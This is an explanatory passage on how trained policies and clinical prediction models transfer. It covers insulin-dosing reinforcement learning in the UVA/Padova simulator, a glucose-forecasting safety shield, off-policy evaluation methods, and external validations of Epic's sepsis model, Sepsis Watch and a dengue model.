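Developers of language models must also choose whether to train for the expected test or more broadly. For models that operate software tools, Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, with typing errors, languages and tool failures varied at random during training. They cite a study in which an older model, GPT-5, made errors in 13.5% of its tool calls when users wrote in English and 28.5% when they wrote in Chinese. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to behave well. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Broader training, such as practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas, improved behaviour even in very different situations. Such results may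 be hard to repeat. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

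## Evaluating decisions on simulators and past records

Developers can test a treatment or control policy before it acts on anyone. The easiest test is to run it in the simulator used to train it, but this shows only that training worked. A harder test changes the simulator, for example by testing the policy on a virtual patient not used in training. Developers can also use records of past treatment to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the policy. This is called off-policy evaluation because the recorded decisions came from a different policy. A simulator's outcomes may be wrong. Records contain real outcomes, but only for the treatments doctors chose.

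Researchers have evaluated insulin dosing in all of these ways and, on a small scale, in people. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so too little leaves glucose high, which damages nerves and blood vessels over years, while too much can cause a coma or death within hours. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### The UVA/Padova simulator

Most of this research uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, a controller and an insulin pump. The patient is a set of differential equations. Two of them, simplified here from the version in Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement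 Learning*, follow the glucose in the blood plasma (G_p) and in the tissues (G_t):

dG_p/dt = EGP + R − F − E − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

dG_t/dt = k₁G_p − k₂G_t − U

EGP is the glucose the body produces, R is the glucose arriving from food, F is the brain's constant consumption, E is the loss through urine, and U is the tissues' uptake. The parameters k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between plasma and tissue. Insulin reduces EGP and increases U. Other equations model the delay in its effect, because injected insulin takes time to reach the blood. A controller that keeps adding doses while glucose is still high can therefore cause a dangerous drop later.

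A virtual patient is one set of values for the parameters in these equations. The full simulator has 300 virtual patients, divided equally among children, adolescents and adults.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* also lists new forms of insulin and glucose sensors among the accepted preclinical uses. A developer can therefore go from simulation to a human trial without testing on animals. The FDA has not accepted simulation as a replacement for human trials, and a good simulated result does not mean a controller is approved. Some papers, including *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning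 for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025), call the simulator "FDA-approved", which makes the acceptance sound broader than it is.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner until a 2017 version of the simulator added daily rhythms. A policy could therefore have passed every test in the earlier versions without being tested on a simulated patient whose insulin sensitivity changed during the day.

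### Eight algorithms on unseen virtual patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies that are safe for one virtual patient are also safe for others. They compared eight standard algorithms for training constrained policies across three age groups, on patients with type 1 diabetes using an insulin pump and patients with type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly. The study adapted a type 1 simulator that the FDA had accepted, but that acceptance doesn't cover the adaptation. The adapted version adds type 2 diabetes and doubles the speed at which type 1 patients absorb carbohydrate, which makes their glucose harder to control.

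Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Its 14 inputs include a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. They do not include the patient's insulin sensitivity, so two patients with the same inputs can respond differently to the same dose.

Each policy trained on a single virtual patient from its group, one simulated day at a time. Kwon and colleagues then ran it for seven days on each of the nine other patients in the group. They measured time in range (the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a risk index that rises as glucose becomes dangerously low or high. Their safety requirements were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

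| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
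| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients and neither on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO did badly on both groups, so its problem was training rather than transfer. The other seven had similar results even though they enforce the cost limit in different ways. PPO-Lag, for instance, penalizes cost and raises the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit, while CPO restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. All of these methods apply the limit to the patient used in training.

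Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one patient to represent a shortage of patient data. They did not compare this with training on many virtual patients, the equivalent of domain randomization, which might have closed some of the gap.

The experiment also tests transfer only between simulated patients. An unseen patient has new parameter values but the same equations, so no test includes an illness or drug that the equations leave out.

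### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter, which they call a predictive shield, without retraining the policies. It relies on a learned model that forecasts a patient's glucose over the next two hours. The model produces several candidate forecasts and adds them together with weights that suit the patient. To find the weights w, it minimises

‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

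where G contains the candidate forecasts for recent periods, y contains the glucose changes that followed, and λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The calculation needs some of the new patient's history but no further training.

What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends carbohydrate and discourages any insulin.
- Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts and leaves the decision to the policy, because small forecast errors in this range led to repeated unnecessary corrections.
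- At 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper limit, which is set somewhat under 180.

A penalty makes an action less likely but does not forbid it. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 multiplies the dangerous dose's probability by e⁻⁵, which leaves it at 5.7% after rescaling. With a penalty of 10, it is 0.04%. Kwon and colleagues chose among penalties of 5, 10 and 15 for each algorithm.

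They also prove a guarantee for actions that pass the check. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If an action's lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε, then the true glucose stays at or above 70 during that time with probability at least 1 − α.

The shield's threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10. In the main forecasting test, on held-out days of simulated data, the average error was 2.8 mg/dL. But on unseen patients it ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups, including all three with type 1 diabetes. Overestimates of more than 10 are therefore probably common in those groups, which would make the guarantee weak. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights.

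### What the shield gained

The shield improved most of the policies despite its imperfect forecasts. The table gives the percentage-point change in time in range.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
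| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of 13% to 14% for CPO and PPO-Lag, but these come only from type 2 diabetes with a pump. Judged by their average results, 14 of the 24 combinations in the paper's table met both safety requirements with the shield, compared with 2 without it. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the paper's claim that shielding "effectively restores safety". Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. For CPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, one set of results gives a time in range of 80%, with a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs.

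Forecasting did better than fixed rules. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, a rule-based filter that reacted only to current conditions reduced the frequency of low glucose from 13.3% to 3.5%, but increased the frequency of high glucose from 2.0% to 14.2%. The predictive shield reduced low glucose to 4.0% and left high glucose at 2.4%. The shield can only choose among the policy's proposals, so it could do little for PCPO.

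The main tests assumed that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. When they followed only half, the shield still added 5.0 points to PPO-Lag's time in range, compared with 5.6 points at full compliance in the same series of tests. The shield also made the evaluation of PPO-Lag about 40 times slower, which matters less when decisions are made every five minutes than it would for a walking robot. A more serious obstacle is that the policy and the forecasting model are both given the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

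### Trials in people

A few reinforcement-learning systems have given dosing advice to real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in 16 people, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). In a 16-week study of 15 adults with type 1 diabetes, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a system that adjusts insulin for high-fat meals and exercise.

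Neither trial had a control group, so neither can separate the effect of the algorithm from that of closer attention. They were also too small to establish safety. None of the 16 people in the first trial had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if 17% of patients would have it under the system.

Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025) tested an insulin adviser called ABBA on 202 simulated adults in *Personalized Insulin Adjustment With Reinforcement Learning* and called for its first trial in humans. Its developers have since completed a feasibility study in adults with type 1 diabetes, according to ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management*, and ARTORG Center's *Adaptive Diabetes Management* reports that a study at several clinics is under way. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence. Tundra Space's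 *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists one with 16 participants, scheduled for February to July 2025, comparing an automated insulin system with and without a component trained by reinforcement learning.

Real data can also test one part of a system without putting anyone at risk. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026) trained a glucose predictor entirely on virtual patients, and it predicted which range real patients' glucose would fall in with 91% accuracy. They tested the dosing only in simulation. A predictor that is accurate for the doses people took may still be inaccurate for the doses a new policy would choose, and off-policy evaluation has the same difficulty.

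### Importance weighting

The most direct way to evaluate a policy on past records is to give more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that doctors chose action a for a patient in state s, and π(a|s) the probability under the new policy. The weight of patient i is the product over all decisions

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ),

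and the estimated value of the policy is the average of wᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the patient's outcome. For example, if the policy always gives a drug that doctors gave to a quarter of similar patients, each patient who received it counts four times and the others count zero. The method requires that doctors sometimes chose every action the policy might take, since no weight can make up for a treatment that nobody received.

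The weights become extreme when there are many decisions. Suppose a policy always prescribes the same action, and doctors chose that action half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record follows the policy throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 of 10,000 records do. Each of those has a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If two of the ten patients died, the estimated death rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 56%. With twenty steps, even one matching record would be unlikely.

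Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is 10 in the example. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 3,500 records would match. Records are therefore most informative about policies that change practice least. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased, and it doesn't increase the number of matching records.

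### Models and doubly robust estimates

Model-based estimators use all the records. One approach is to learn a simulator from them and run the new policy in it. A related method, fitted Q evaluation, skips the simulator and learns the expected future reward Q(s, a) directly. It starts with a rough guess for Q and repeatedly fits it to the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the recorded next state and π(s′) the action that the new policy would take there. The average of Q over patients' first states, with the policy's own first actions, is the estimated value. No weights multiply together, so the estimate is much steadier. But if doctors rarely took the action π(s′) in such states, Q there is an extrapolation, and later rounds of fitting spread the error to other states.

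A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision with recorded outcome y, the estimate is the average over patients of

q(s, π(s)) + w · (y − q(s, a)),

where q is the model's predicted outcome and w is the importance weight.

Suppose a policy gives a drug to all of 1,000 similar patients. Doctors had given it to 250 of them, of whom 40 (16%) died. A model that predicts a 10% risk of death with the drug predicts 25 deaths among the 250, which is 15 too few. Doctors treated one in four patients, so each treated patient has a weight of 4. The correction is 4 × 15/1,000, or 6 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 16%. If the analyst wrongly assumed that doctors treated half the patients, the weight would be 2, but a model that correctly predicted 16% would need no correction. The estimate is right if either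 the model or the weights are right. If the model predicts 10% and the weight is 2, both are wrong and the estimate is 13%.

For a series of decisions, the estimator applies the same correction at each step. Where the model is inaccurate, the estimator still depends on long products of weights, and there are again too few matching records.

### Reasons that are missing from the record

All these estimators assume that the record contains every factor that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Suppose some patients look gravely ill to their doctors, but nobody writes it down. The doctors give a drug to most of those patients and to few of the others.

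| | Looks ill, drug | Looks ill, no drug | Others, drug | Others, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |
| Risk of death | 40% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths | 96 | 30 | 7 | 56 |

The drug helps both groups. If all 1,000 patients received it, 15.5% would die, compared with 22% if nobody did. But an analyst who cannot tell the groups apart sees that 27% of treated patients and 14% of untreated patients died. Importance weighting, fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all produce estimates in which the drug nearly doubles the risk of death. More records of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the error.

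Randomising treatment removes this problem because the doctor's impression no longer affects who gets the drug. Any simulator test in which the policy alone chooses the dose also avoids it.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about these methods concerns sepsis. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They trained it on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with a reward based on survival. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, and the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. They then evaluated it by weighted importance sampling on a second database, from many American hospitals. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched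 its recommendations.

In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. That year, Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for judging such studies. They advised readers to ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future use. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the guidelines, so the two sides agreed on much of what a convincing evaluation requires. Komorowski's team also responded to reviews of its work with a longer account of its methods.

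The second database addresses only part of the criticism. It shows that the result was not specific to one hospital's records, but doctors everywhere tend to give vasopressors to the patients who look worst, so the same bias can appear in both databases. The four-hour steps make this bias harder to correct. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor responds within the hour, the collapse and the drug can be recorded in the same row of data, without showing which came first.

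The low mortality among patients with matching doses is weak evidence too. Doctors and an algorithm are more likely to agree about a stable patient who needs little treatment, and such patients usually survive.

Later studies have examined narrower decisions. Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to start one additional drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. Their rule would have given it to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, so the two disagreed about at least 56% of patients. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had lower odds of death. A patient's treatment can differ from a policy in far fewer ways when the policy only decides when to start a drug than when it repeatedly chooses among 25 doses. The result still depends on the records including the doctors' reasons for their choices, which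 a randomised trial would not require.

### GLUCOSE and its external test

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, applied the approach to insulin. Their policy, GLUCOSE, recommends an hourly dose during the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on 5,228 patients at one Boston hospital and tested it on 920 others there and on 649 patients from a database of 208 American hospitals. The training method lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records, so the policy is less likely to recommend doses with little evidence behind them.

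GLUCOSE's recommended dose exactly matched the doctors' dose 27% of the time at the original hospital and 20% of the time in the external records. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, the chance of matching for a full day would be less than one in a trillion. In practice, the records that matched all day would mostly belong to patients who needed no insulin. Importance weighting would therefore be of little use, and Desman and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation.

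| | Doctors | GLUCOSE (estimated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | −1.29 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| External records | −1.02 | −0.63 | 0.39 |

The values are discounted totals of an hourly reward, and a full day in the ideal glucose range would score about 0.6. The estimated advantage was 70% smaller in the external records. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the policy. Following the AI Clinician study, they trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate on the original hospital's test patients. The best of 200 noisy estimates is usually too high. The smaller figure is fairer because the external records weren't used to choose the policy.

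Even that figure depends on how the researchers defined the reward. The reward is highest, at +0.2, for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL. At 100 it is about −0.5, although Desman and colleagues count anything from 70 to 180 as appropriate control. A doctor who aimed for 120 would lose reward every hour while keeping the patient within the accepted range. The policy and the doctors differed most when glucose was close to 140. In the external records, doctors gave an average of 6.7 units then, and GLUCOSE recommended 1.6. Some of GLUCOSE's advantage may therefore come from aiming for a different glucose level rather than from better control.

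The external patients were also a small, selected group. Desman and colleagues excluded 4,838 patients whose records did not show the exact time or dose of insulin or certain other drugs. They found that GLUCOSE would recommend similar doses for most of the excluded patients, but they could not estimate whether the recommended doses would have helped because they did not know what those patients had received.

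Specialists reviewed the recommendations for 20 patients. On average, GLUCOSE's hourly doses differed from those of two senior endocrinologists by 0.9 units at the original hospital and 1.9 units in the external records, compared with 2.0 and 2.2 units for the treating doctors' doses. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the algorithm, rated its recommendations at least as safe as the human ones. This is useful evidence, independent of the reward and of fitted Q evaluation, that the doses are reasonable. But the reviewers were judging what would probably have happened, since no patient was given a dose on GLUCOSE's recommendation. Desman and colleagues propose first running the policy silently alongside current practice, then testing it in a clinical trial.

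## Testing at the destination

Simulators and other hospitals' records can suggest how a model will perform at its destination, but someone still has to test it there. The table lists the main tests, from least to most demanding.

| Test | What the testers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Run the model on source patients left out of its training | The model did not merely memorise its training patients |
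| Temporal validation | Run it on later patients at the same site | It still worked at that site at the later date |
| External validation | Run it on patients from another place or population | It worked in that place and period |
| Silent trial | Run it live at the target and hide its output from staff | It works on the target's live data |
| Outcome trial | Compare patients treated with and without its output | Using it helps patients at the sites that took part |

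In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) count temporal validation as a kind of external validation because it uses new patients. Developers may call a model "validated" after any of these tests. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn that readers can mistake the word for approval, even though many validated models perform poorly.

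Internal validation can miss a serious fault because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients and share its peculiarities. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out patients. When researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures in similar patients, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The network had apparently learned which scanners and orders went with fractures, and that pattern was the same in the training and test images.

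### Silent trials and outcome trials

In a silent trial, or silent deployment, software logs the model's output for current patients without showing it to staff, and evaluators later compare it with what happened, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months.

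Live data can differ from archived data. A blood result stamped 10:00 in an archive may not have reached the record until 11:30, so a model tested on the archive gets the result 90 minutes early. A silent trial can expose this kind of error, but it cannot establish whether nurses would act on the alerts or whether acting on them would help. Silent trials are also run in different ways, and the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a finding that there is no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

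*AI as an intervention* argues that the ideal evaluation measures what happens to patients, but acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive. Sepsis trials also have to be large. About 10% of the septic patients in Wong and colleagues' study of four American health systems died in hospital. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to 8% would need about 3,200 septic patients in each group, or 6,400 in total, compared with 7,401 in the whole study. According to *All models are local* (2023), researchers rarely measure a model's clinical impact, and external validation often becomes the last test before a hospital uses the model.

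### Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). These figures imply that the alerts caught about a third of septic patients, compared with almost a fifth if the same number of alerts had been given out at random.

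Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what to count as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

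The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 15:00. An evaluator who compares the score only with the formal criteria would credit the model with warning almost three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

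The hospital, the definition of sepsis and the treatment of late scores all changed together, so the fall to 0.63 doesn't measure transfer alone. Testers could separate the effects by applying Epic's definition to Michigan's patients and Michigan's definition to the source patients. But Michigan's figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know whether the alerts will give its staff new information.

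### Which hospitals did worse

A later study examined version 1 of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

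This explanation is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, which tend to occur together at large referral centres. The pattern is still a problem for buyers, because hospitals with many septic patients have the most to gain from a good alert.

### Version 2, tuned at every site

Epic released the second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. For each site, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

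| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

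Every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so the study is in effect four temporal validations, each testing a locally tuned model on later patients at the same site. It supports the claim that Epic's procedure of tuning and then deploying the model worked reasonably well at these four systems. It doesn't test whether a model can move unchanged from one hospital to another, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned version.

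Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The researchers also chose these thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured performance. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, so it may not get the sensitivity it intended.

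The differences in positive predictive value reflect false-alarm rates as well as prevalence. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's alerts more reliable. But they were right less often because Michigan's false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

Length of stay may account for part of that gap. A patient counts as a false alarm if any score passes the threshold, and the typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score independently had a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm, 17% of patients with 93 scores would have at least one, and 2% of those with 11 would. Real scores are not independent, since a patient's score at 10:15 resembles the one at 10:00, so the true effect is probably smaller.

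### Patients left out of the test

On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because early scores had proved unreliable. They then had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour, since the model had no usable score for them. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases.

A hospital has to treat these patients too. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that no alert was needed, but the 60% figure still does not apply to every patient who arrives. The number of patients it leaves out depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns a blood count.

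To address the dispute over timing, the researchers repeated the analysis using only scores from before clinicians first showed suspicion by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites.

Version 1 also ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, so version 2 was clearly better at every site. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design problems.

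### How the scoring changes the result

Version 2 looks weaker when judged by individual alerts, which is how staff receive them. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were still inaccurate.

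Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% per patient for version 2, but only 0.62 and 4% per score. A hospital that compared one vendor's per-patient figure with another's per-score figure could easily choose the worse product.

The choice of scoring method can also obscure a failed transfer. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on US intensive-care records and applied unchanged to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. When the researchers counted every hourly score, its AUROC fell from 0.84 on the US data to 0.67 in Berlin. When they used one score per patient, at a fixed time before onset, the Berlin AUROC was 0.61. Comparing the US 0.84 with the Berlin 0.61 would therefore overstate the loss.

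Even the drop to 0.67 has more than one possible cause. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The network also used information about which measurements were missing, which depends on local habits.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Duke University's hospitals developed a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, for use in the emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) describes its introduction at a single centre and leaves open whether it would work elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the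 four sites.

This is the best result among the sepsis transfers described here, and it is evidence that such models can work at a new site. The emergency department setting probably helped. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's version 2 performed better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and they cite earlier research that sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict. Summa's results therefore support moving the model between emergency departments but provide little evidence for using it on a ward.

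False alarms would still be common. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. It ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so on average about a fifth of alerts would be correct.

### A dengue model moved from Vietnam to Thailand

A study of dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, shows how the choice of outcome affects transfer. Sangkaew, Cracknell Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, trained models on 2,245 children with dengue in Vietnam and tested them on 524 in Thailand. One outcome was dengue shock syndrome, in which fluid leaks from the blood vessels until the circulation fails. The other also included children with moderate leakage but no shock. The table gives results for a logistic regression.

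| | Shock | Shock or moderate leakage |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Vietnam | 0.789 | 0.741 |
| AUROC, Thailand | 0.677 | 0.624 |
| Calibration slope, Vietnam | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Calibration slope, Thailand | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Calibration intercept, Thailand | 0.19 | 1.64 |

The slopes well below 1 mean the predictions were too extreme in Thailand. The intercept measures whether the predicted risks are too low or too high overall, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is correct. The intercept of 0.19 for shock means the true odds were about 1.2 times the predicted odds, and the 1.64 for the broader outcome means they were about five times as high as predicted.

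Shock is hard to overlook, but doctors find moderate leakage only if they look for it. All the Thai children were in hospital, and 35% had recorded moderate leakage. More than half of the Vietnamese children stayed at home, and the researchers assumed they had none, which left a recorded rate of 8%. Much of the error in the predicted risk of leakage may therefore come from differences in how closely doctors watched the children.

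The poor ranking may also reflect which children were in the study. When Sangkaew and colleagues built and tested models only on hospitalised Vietnamese children, the best AUROC for the broader outcome was 0.648, not much higher than the 0.624 in Thailand. Hospitalised children are more alike than children with dengue in general, which makes them harder to rank in either country.

The logistic regression raised far fewer false alarms than the World Health Organization's checklist of warning signs, but it missed 26% of the Thai children who went into shock, compared with 6% for the checklist. Only 36 Thai children had shock, so these percentages are imprecise. Sangkaew and colleagues consider the model's performance on the Thai data good, but the data date from 1994 to 2008, and they call for new tests on current patients.

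### Predicting performance at the next hospital

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a 2026 meta-analysis that pooled 22 external validations of Epic's models, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model includes local tuning. That is a fair objection to using 0.65 as an estimate for version 2, but the average for every model, not just the sepsis model, was lower than Epic's own figure.

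Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies of different sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913. Most studies developed or tested models on past records, and up to half drew on the same few public databases. When a study compared several models, Lee and colleagues generally used the best model's result. Their average is therefore closer to what developers can achieve on familiar data than to what a new hospital should expect.

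The 95% confidence interval for the average AUROC is 0.887 to 0.933. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a comparable model's AUROC would probably fall in a new setting, is wider, from 0.660 to 0.983. A hospital manager needs the prediction interval, which includes both poor and nearly perfect models.

### Poor results caused by a different mix of patients

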